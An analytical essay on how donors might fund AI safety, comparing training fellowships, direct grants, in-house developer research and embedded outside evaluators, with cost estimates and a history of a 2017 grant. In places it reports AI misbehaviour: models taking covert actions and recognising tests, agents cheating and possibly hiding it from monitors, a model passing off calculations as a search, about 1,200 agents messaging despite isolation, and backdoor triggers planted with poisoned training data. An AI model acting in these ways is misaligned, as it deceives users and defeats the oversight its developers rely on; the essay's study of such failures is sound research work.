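The field's advantage depends heavily on f, the share of donors' money that would still go to AI safety if someone else funded the programme they would have supported. If new donors make it almost certain that a training programme finds money, raising p to 0.9, a falls only from 0.82 to 0.73, provided that those donors would spend most of the money they save on AI safety. But Anthropic's employees have many other causes to choose from. If only a fifth of what they save goes to safety, f is 0.2 and, with p still at 0.9, a drops to 0.28.

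## What a dollar of field-building produces

A gift can achieve little even if nobody else would have made it. If it pays for a training place and the fellow would have become a safety researcher anyway, the field gains only what the fellow learned from the programme. To work out the cost per research-year (c), a funder has to follow people from their application to the research they do years later, and most published figures cover a much shorter period.

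MATS, a nonprofit fellowship in Berkeley and London, pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. It has published more about its alumni than most programmes, and reports having supported over 500 researchers since late 2021.

### From applicants to research

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS (2026), and about 120 received offers. The loss to the field depends on how many of the roughly 2,000 rejected applicants would have done good research with a place. Adding up applications over the years overstates the loss further, because it counts repeat applicants more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* notes that 569 of the 2,200 had applied before. Still, some rejections are probably a loss. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS and has an interest in expanding the programme, wrote when the acceptance rate was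 about 15% that many rejected applicants were "very proficient researchers or engineers" without better options.

A funder paying for places at MATS needs to know what one more place costs. Kidd estimated $40,800 for 2026. In the summer, $27,000 of that went on a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute, which left $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and staff. MATS raised the compute budget to $8,000 a month for the autumn cohort, so a three-month place now costs about $53,000 if the other costs have not changed. An extra place goes to someone the programme would otherwise have rejected, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to assume that an extra fellow will do as well as past fellows did on average.

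Mentoring takes research time that doesn't appear in a programme's budget. MATS has about 100 mentors per cohort, many from developers and established nonprofits. If a mentor spends half a day a week on each fellow for 12 weeks, a cohort of 120 fellows uses nearly three person-years of senior research time.

Most programmes then report how many graduates work in AI safety.

| Group | Result | Evidence |
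| --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, first four programmes | 78% in alignment work, 1.4% in AI capabilities | Self-reported survey in 2024, 72 answers, 46% response rate |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | About 80% in AI safety, about 10% founded an organisation or team | The programme's own figures |
| Astra, first cohort | Over 80% full-time in AI safety | The programme's own figure |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 alignment course | 123 of 342 roughly full-time in AI safety, up from 18 at the start | Staff judgement from public profiles and a 2024 survey |

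The 78% comes from Richards, who also reports that 29 of those percentage points were people doing independent research rather than holding a job or internship. If every alumnus who didn't answer the survey had left the field, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them had stayed, it would be 90%. The true share is more likely to be near the high end. A separate count, based on the public profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, gave a share close to MATS's, but it was a quick count with no formal definition of safety work.

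Adding programmes' totals together counts some people twice, because each programme can truthfully include the same researcher. Of 647 alumni in that count, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, and seven people had moved directly between MATS and ARENA, a technical training course.

The more serious error is to credit a programme with graduates who would have entered the field without it. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, is unusually open about this. Of the 105 additional people working in AI safety after its course, 85 already wanted such a career when they applied, and BlueDot says the course got them there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else today without the course. So the course changed the direction of fewer than 6% of its participants, although 36% now work in the field.

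Even a graduate who would not otherwise have entered the field may not increase its size, if the employer would have hired another good candidate instead. Alumni answers suggest this happens. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 people credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills let the field do more, but a stronger résumé or a reference may mostly affect who gets the job. The 123 respondents chose to take part, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound.

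The funder ultimately wants research that somebody uses. Papers are easier to count, and MATS fellows have co-authored more than 160, but MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* calls publication a narrow outcome that misses other kinds of impact. Averages also mislead when a cohort includes founders. MATS alumni have co-founded more than 30 organisations and teams, including Apollo Research, whose chief executive says it almost certainly would not exist without the programme. An organisation that keeps ten researchers in the field for four years, when they would otherwise have left, adds 40 research-years, which can outweigh everything else a cohort does.

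### The 2023 models

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned an early attempt to turn all this into numbers. Its models count quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), one QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how models withstand inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model adds up a career:

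QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral runs over 60 years. The role value is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. A programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Anyone who did would work from year 2 to year 60, so each student contributes an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme they would have chosen topics irrelevant to safety, so all 11.6 QARYs count as its benefit, or 58 per million dollars. The model then adds complications one at a time to its estimates for four student programmes, and the results, in QARYs per million dollars, change a great deal.

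| Factors included | Atlas (high-school programme) | MLSS (summer course) | University student group | Undergraduate stipends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost and number of students | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| + career odds and roles | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| + ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| + productivity, time discount, leaving AI | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The results depend mostly on two inputs, the relevance of a research topic and the time discount. Relevance is a matter of opinion, and two plausible opinions can produce results a thousand times apart. The time discount is 20% a year, on the argument that early researchers shape a young field more than later ones do, so one research-year today is worth about six research-years eight years from now. Somebody who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better models will be available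 to study, would value a research-year today at 0.23 of one eight years from now. Large changes to labour costs, fixed costs or job prospects each changed the results by less than a factor of about three.

QARYs are easy to misread as years of work. In the model's baseline for comparison, paying a talented scientist $500,000 for one year yields 84 QARYs, or about $6,000 each, although only one person is working for one year. The total is high because the scientist is assumed to be ten times as able as average and to work on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying those factors gives 100, which small adjustments reduce to 84. One reader who checked the published code found ability set to 1 and asked where the factor of ten was.

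A companion model estimates that a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference produced 150 QARYs, or about 29,000 per million dollars. That is about 6,000 times the figure for Atlas, a gap that reflects the model's inputs more than the event itself. Most of the inputs began as quick guesses, which the Center's staff and practitioners then adjusted, and the published analysis is presented as a starting point for discussion. It is most useful for ranking similar programmes, because a mistaken discount rate affects them all in much the same way.

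Some outside evidence supports the good results for student groups. When Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in or near the field in 2023, a quarter of them named a university group, unprompted, among the four biggest influences on their careers. But the sample came partly from organisations that do this kind of work, and it left out people whom a group had failed to interest.

### A training place and a research grant compared

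The calculation below follows 100 MATS-style places. Here c measures only what a filled place adds compared with an empty one, because additionality (a) already covers whether another donor would have paid for the places.

| Step | For 100 places |
| --- | --- |
| Cost at $53,000 each | $5.3 million |
| Graduates who work in safety | 70 |
| Of these, would not have entered the field | 14, staying four years each: 56 research-years |
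| Of these, would have entered six months later | 56, gaining half a year each: 28 research-years |
| Total | 84 research-years |
| After halving for jobs that others would have filled | 42 research-years |
| Training cost per additional research-year | $126,000 |

I put the number in safety at 70 rather than 80 because the published figures are probably too high. The 14 new entrants are a fifth of the 70, close to BlueDot's 20 in 105. One alumnus told MATS that the programme had sped things up by more than six months, so half a year is possible, but one answer can't establish an average. The four-year stay and the halving are guesses. I left research done during the programme out of the table because I assume it roughly makes up for the mentors' lost time.

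Counting four years for each of the 80% of graduates would have given 320 research-years at about $17,000 each. The $126,000 figure is higher mostly because it accounts for what would have happened otherwise.

Training is only part of the cost, because someone must then pay the researcher. Astra's stipend and research budget come to about $281,000 over a full year. Anthropic's fellows recently paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, which would come to $300,000 for 2,000 hours. Adding $300,000 for the work to the $126,000 for training makes c about $430,000 for the training route. The training funder pays only the $126,000, and the employer or its donors pay the rest.

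A direct research grant has no training stage, and the work can start within weeks. A year of one researcher's time costs $300,000, but that year is additional only if the researcher would not otherwise have worked on safety. If 40% of grantees would have found another safety job, the cost per additional research-year is $300,000 / 0.6 = $500,000. The 2023 baseline needs no such adjustment because it assumes that its scientist would otherwise do nothing relevant.

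The estimates for the two routes are too close to show which is better. A grant to someone about to leave the field for lack of money costs only $300,000 per additional research-year, so a funder can learn more by asking applicants about their other offers than by refining the averages.

### Shortages of mentors, managers and grantmakers

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations said they lacked senior people who could supervise juniors, so even those with money hired mainly people who needed little supervision. This affects the halving in the example, because if employers can take on only a fixed number of juniors, most graduates displace someone else. If 80% of the work would have happened anyway, the 84 research-years fall to about 17, the training cost rises to $315,000 per research-year, and c reaches about $615,000.

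Grantmakers are scarce too. The newsletter The Counterfactual estimates that the field has 30 to 60 grantmakers and a few thousand workers. It also notes that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away $140 million in a year with three investigators, or about $47 million each. With so little time per grant, investigators can easily miss good but unusual projects.

Money can relieve some of these shortages, but slowly. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship stream that trains junior grantmakers inside that team. A grantmaker at Coefficient reported that his team had roughly tripled its staff and its grants without a fall in average quality, though this is the team's own assessment. The Counterfactual suggests offering senior researchers at developers $500,000 to $1 million a year to move into safety. That salary would be well spent if the researcher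 could supervise five juniors who would otherwise have left the field.

*The Counterfactual* argues that mass media and political campaigns could absorb billions of dollars immediately. Leicht, in *The Flood*, is more doubtful. He points to a New York congressional primary in which a candidate who had championed AI safety lost despite about $19 million in support. In his view, only a handful of policy groups in Washington can take the money that developers' staff will soon have, and new groups need time to recruit experienced people and test their message. That is a reason to fund new groups now, before the large donations arrive.

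For a funder with $10 million, this weakens the case for adding places at an existing programme. Paying for research managers or experienced mentors may do more, because each one makes several junior researchers more useful.

### Benefits that arrive late

The benefits of training arrive over several years, and those years may not be available if AI systems soon take over most research or become too powerful to correct. In the example, if only two useful years remain after graduation, the 14 new entrants contribute 28 research-years instead of 56. The total after halving falls to 28, and c rises to about $490,000, roughly level with the direct grant. With one useful year, c is about $550,000. The cost of the direct grant does not change, because the researcher starts at once.

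The effect is smaller than one might expect for short fellowships, because much of their benefit comes from getting people to work sooner. Programmes for undergraduates lose far more of their value, because a student who starts research in four years contributes nothing in either of these cases. A funder who takes short timelines seriously should therefore prefer people who are nearly ready to work, while one who expects decades can give more weight to university groups and stipends.

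### AI systems that do safety research

AI systems already do some of the work these programmes train people to do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described AI agents working on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as supervisor, and Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the test to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and leaks of private information.

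For each failure, five agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then proposed a training method in a short paper.
2. A monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.
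4. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks and threw out any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

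The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year in technical safety research (2.5 years on average) had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the human proposals.

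The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best favours lucky scores. But five agents working for 48 hours cost only about $960 before chip time, at about $4 an hour each, while a single human proposal that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

Anthropic also tried the approach on a larger system, giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts, and Anthropic warns that future models may hide cheating better.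 Anthropic sells the model that did the work and has an interest in the conclusion, but it has released the software so that others can repeat the experiment.

These results lower the value of training people to run standard experiments on problems with good benchmarks. The value of training people to decide what to measure falls less. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the method depends on someone building several good benchmarks. Many safety problems have no benchmark, either because the failure is rare or because nobody can yet tell a right answer from a wrong one.

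Humans may not keep supplying the ideas. Thirty runs that started from human proposals did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents mostly refined known techniques, and 98% of their methods against flattery used the same published technique. But when the researchers accepted only novel proposals, the winning method against flattery scored 64 for novelty, compared with 36 for the human ideas.

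The people MATS interviewed expect hiring standards to rise. They said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept poor code, and that demand for junior technical staff would fall within two to five years. On balance, I think automation lowers the value of the average junior place and raises the value of experienced researchers and compute. A funder can adjust quality (q) accordingly and ask a programme how much of a fellow's time is spent on work an AI agent could do for $4 an hour.

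### Graduates who join developers

Many of the people whose training donors fund end up at frontier developers. MATS lists more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other organisations, but doesn't say how many work at each. Its 2025 survey doesn't make this clear either. It lists every respondent in one cohort as working at a frontier lab and 94% as working at an AI safety organisation, so the categories overlap or contain errors.

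Few alumni seem to have moved into building more capable models so far. Only one of the 72 respondents in the 2024 survey reported such work, though MATS later listed three alumni doing it. Two of them were at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. In the wider count of nine fellowships, about 4.5% of alumni (some 30 people) worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. These moves count towards harm (h).

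Graduates who join a developer's safety team still do safety research, but donors have paid to train them. If 25 of the 100 fellows in the example went to developers, about $1.3 million of the $5.3 million would have gone to training staff for companies that could easily have paid for the training. Developers already contribute by lending mentors. A funder could also ask them to repay the cost of each fellow they hire, which would fund a place for another fellow.

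## What work inside a developer can do that outside work cannot

A researcher at a frontier developer can do some work that one at a nonprofit cannot, because the developer has models nobody else has seen, a great deal of compute and a product in which it can use the results. These advantages raise quality (q) and adoption (u), but each research-year costs more (c). Outside work has its own advantages, and since October 2026 some outsiders have also had desks inside the companies.

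### Access, compute and a short path to use

Access is the hardest of these to buy. Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally. The danger also depends partly on the company's own monitoring, which a test of the model doesn't cover, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument, since the main model involved was internal.

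In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published a study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's access to its models o3 and o4-mini let it retrain them to reason about rules against covert action before acting. Apollo then tested them in situations that encourage a model to hide something, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from about 13% to 0.4%. The retrained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

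Apollo could not have run this experiment alone, because only OpenAI could retrain o3 and show Apollo the model's unedited reasoning. A university could repeat the experiment on a model that anyone can download, but the result would be weak evidence about o3.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions another joint finding about reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for answers that score well). As training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for. Researchers need copies of the model from several stages of training to see this happen, and normally only the developer has those.

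Compute is different because a funder can pay for it. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, tested how many malicious documents in a model's training data it takes to plant a hidden trigger. They trained dozens of models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

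Outsiders with enough money could have run this study. By a rough estimate, one model of the largest size takes 14,000 hours on a high-end chip, or $35,000 at $2.50 an hour, so the whole study might cost a university $1 million. The same experiment on a frontier model would cost far more than a funder with $10 million could pay.

A method that OpenAI published in June 2026 is the clearest example of how directly a developer can apply a safety result to its own product. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI replays past user conversations, with privacy protections, and has an unreleased model answer them so that researchers can estimate how often it will misbehave after release. OpenAI reports that the method improved its forecasts and helped it find "calculator hacking" before release. In that case, a model did sums in its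 web browser and presented this as a search.

An outside team could replay conversations that volunteers have made public, but these may differ a lot from what OpenAI's users ask, and the team would still need the unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers can also take a fault straight to the people who train the model, whereas an outside team has to persuade the company first, as FAR.AI did with Google. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the reported gains, because the conversations are private.

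### What an in-house research-year costs

Three published figures help to estimate c for in-house work. The Counterfactual's proposed salaries of $500,000 to $1 million for senior researchers at developers suggest roughly what such people earn. Anthropic gives its fellows compute worth about $180,000 a year, and permanent staff probably use more. In July and August 2026, three outside investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of API credits in six days, or $22,000 per person per day. At that rate, one person working 230 days a year would use about $5 million.

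| Item | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | The Counterfactual's range |
| Compute | $180,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | Low figure from Anthropic's fellowship, the others assumed |
| Managers, engineers' support, offices | $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$780,000** | **$1,300,000** | **$2,200,000** | |

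The middle figure of $1.3 million is about three times the $430,000 for a research-year that begins with a training place. Compute is the weakest part of the estimate. API prices include the developer's profit, so the same work costs the company less, but large training experiments can cost far more than the compute figure in the table. Junior staff earn less than the pay figure in the table, while share awards can raise senior staff's pay well above it.

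### What researchers gain by staying outside

*The case for independent AI safety funding*, written soon after the Frontier Model Forum's members announced their AI Safety Fund in 2023, argues that outside research needs its own donors. Companies have an incentive to prefer safety measures that help their finances and to play down risks that could hurt sales. They also choose problems that suit their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities. Outsiders may find it easier to disagree in public. The piece is hardly neutral, since its own organisation had already made grants of the kind it recommends. Its claim that companies don't focus on training newcomers is also dated, because Anthropic now runs a fellowship.

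The point about disagreement has held up better. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An outsider cannot judge who is right, but employees who read about the dismissals may well become more cautious either way.

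An outside reviewer can also reach a different conclusion from the company and publish it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger that AI systems will take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone inside Anthropic may have thought so too, but readers of the company's report would not necessarily have found out.

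Outsiders can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Probably none of the four would have given a competitor's safety team this access. Because METR published the results, all four companies and their smaller rivals can learn from them.

Outside evaluators may influence governments, but a funder should not treat this as established. Governments have an obvious reason to prefer evidence from someone other than the company concerned, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified to the US Senate on misaligned AI. However, lawmakers also listen to the heads of the companies, and it is hard to point to a rule that exists because of an outside evaluation.

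### What companies publish and what they leave out

Counts of papers give a rough idea of which methods companies neglect. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024) collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and sorted them into nine approaches. Three areas had few papers or none, and the researchers did not expect companies to have much more reason to work on them later:

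- Multi-agent safety is the study of what goes wrong when many AI systems interact.
- Safety by design means building systems whose structure gives some assurance of safe behaviour.
- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it.

The gap in multi-agent safety looks more serious now than it did in 2024. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, said afterwards there were no "good approaches" for overseeing agents that work together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Outside funding for multi-agent safety in 2024 might have helped, though nobody can know.

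The forecast about model organisms was less accurate. Anthropic has since done a lot of this work, including the study in which one model transmitted a preference for owls to another. A funder should therefore check what companies have published recently before calling a topic neglected.

Paper counts also leave out safeguards that a company builds without writing a paper and tests that it describes only in the documents it releases with a model. A minor paper counts as much as a breakthrough. Many papers have authors both inside and outside a company, so the company's total includes some outside work. A low count could mean that a developer does little safety research or that it keeps much of it private.

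### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July incident is the best-documented case of outsiders working on private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in detail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. OpenAI invited them for two days and later for four more. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and they interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

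OpenAI and the investigators agreed to cover only seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, as well as OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers were also blocked from using. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR acknowledges in The Decoder that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

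The most concrete benefit of independence was better data. OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out in a draft that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, of agents that had used the message board. To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the investigators had a record of a little over 90% of that activity. OpenAI might have done all this without the investigators, but readers would then have had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

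The investigators were less independent in other ways. They depend on companies to invite them back, and they write that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redacting, although they stand by their conclusions. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They found no case of the model lying to them but could not rule this out. With more money, they could have hired more readers, but nobody could have read everything in six days.

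### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI promised to match it. If both kept their promises, in-house teams would lose much of their advantage in access. Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to doing so.

METR began to receive this access under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became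 more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may dispute in public | None named |
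| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much as at the second level | METR |

The consultancy Accenture is a more doubtful choice. Under Anthropic's own criteria, which also cover financial dependence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but its managers still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding, which a philanthropic funder could supply.

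METR has already published a large study of Anthropic, though it began before the September promise and is separate from it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

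METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

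OpenAI's November agreements are more limited, most clearly in METR's case. In October METR had proposed a broad assessment of a developer's agents and their worst plausible effects. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than that proposal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI told NPR assessors may ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance, but that does little to reassure an employee who wants to raise a problem quietly.

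The agreements do contain one useful protection. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo has learned from an employee, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, according to Mowshowitz. This gives OpenAI somewhat less reason to stay silent. None of the four assessors seems to have published findings under the new agreements yet, so it is too early to know how the terms will work in practice.

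### How safety research can add to the danger

Some safety research makes models more useful and so gives companies a reason to build them faster. A disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly as a safety method. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. Later that year the method helped make ChatGPT a success, and other companies hurried to catch up.

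Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, argued in 2023 that the research had sped up AI only modestly. He thought that commercial developers would soon have found a similar technique, and that safety researchers needed to get past the simplest approach to study harder problems. Critics reply that a year or two of extra time would have been very valuable. Both sides have to guess what would have happened otherwise. It seems fair to count some harm (h) for research that makes a model more dependable at everything its customers want, and little or none for tests of deception or methods of checking compliance with a treaty.

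Dependable models may also speed up AI research. METR tentatively estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If alignment research makes developers willing to hand more work to their models, it can add to that acceleration. Outside work carries a similar risk, because an evaluator who published everything about a company's methods could help its competitors.

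Safety research can also lead developers to take more risk, much as better brakes may lead people to drive faster. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues, 2022) models this effect. It assumes that developers compete for a prize, that each divides its effort between safety and performance, and that higher performance is more dangerous for the same safety effort. In this model, a discovery that makes safety easier to achieve reduces the risk at any given level of performance, but it also makes higher performance more attractive. Total risk rises if the extra performance adds more risk than the discovery removes.

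A much simpler example with one developer shows the condition. Let P be the performance it chooses and A the quality of the available safety methods. The chance of disaster is P/A. Without a disaster the developer gains P, and with one it loses 1, so it chooses P to maximise

(1 − P/A) × P − P/A

With A = 2, the developer's best choice of performance is P = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If research doubles A to 4, the risk at that level of performance would fall to 12.5%. But the developer's best choice is now P = 1.5, which raises the risk to 37.5%. The developer is better off, while everyone who shares the danger but not the profit is worse off.

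If performance also costs P² to build, the best P rises only from 0.17 to 0.30 when A doubles, and the risk falls from 8.3% to 7.5%. In this example, doubling A makes the world more dangerous only if performance more than doubles in response. Limited compute and strict regulation both hold performance back, so safety research is more likely to reduce total risk where they apply. This condition is hard to check for real companies, because nobody has measured how much more risk they accept when a safety method improves.

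### Choosing q and u

The benchmark for q can be a year's work by a capable independent researcher with an ordinary grant and public models. In-house work should get a higher q only when the project needs private access or unusual amounts of compute. A funder can ask the team what it would lose by using the best downloadable model. If it would lose little, q should stay near 1, even at a famous company. A result that several developers can use should also get a higher q, because u is a probability and can't rise above 1 to reflect multiple uses.

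To set u, a funder should find out who would have to change something because of the result. An in-house team can name the group that trains the next model and that group's deadline for an answer. An outside team can show that a developer has agreed to receive its findings, or that a regulator has asked for them. A team's record of how often its earlier results led to a change is better evidence than either.

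| Work | q | u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-house safety work | 2 | 0.5 |
| Outside evaluation with deep access | 2 | 0.35 |
| Independent research on public models | 1 | 0.2 |
| Methods no company has reason to pursue | 1, with a very wide range | 0.1 |

These starting values are judgements, because nobody has published adoption rates for safety research. At $1.3 million per research-year, in-house work yields about 0.77 benchmark research-years in use per million dollars, before adjusting for additionality or redirection. Independent research, at $430,000 per research-year, yields about 0.47. If only a quarter of in-house results reach a product, the in-house figure falls to 0.38, below the figure for independent research.

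## How much say a funder gets

At the starting values above, a $10 million gift to Anthropic adds less than one benchmark research-year, so the case for it rests mostly on influence (i), the change in the company's decisions. The best-documented attempt by a donor to gain that kind of influence is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which cost $10 million a year.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

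OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $30 million in general support over three years and a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

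In its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. Its argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to combine top researchers, work at the leading edge and an explicit aim of building transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly.
2. If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.
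3. Nobody could plan well ten years ahead, so a close relationship with OpenAI would be more useful than any particular line of research.
4. A small chance of a very large effect justified a large grant.

Open Philanthropy also hoped the connection would give safety research more legitimacy and better career prospects. It called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with itself, though it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely because it thought keeping some breakthroughs secure might be safer. By the time of the grant, it knew of no clear remaining disagreements but thought new ones might well arise.

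The two organisations had close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made the partnership easier to arrange, but they also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI independently. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the partnership before it was published.

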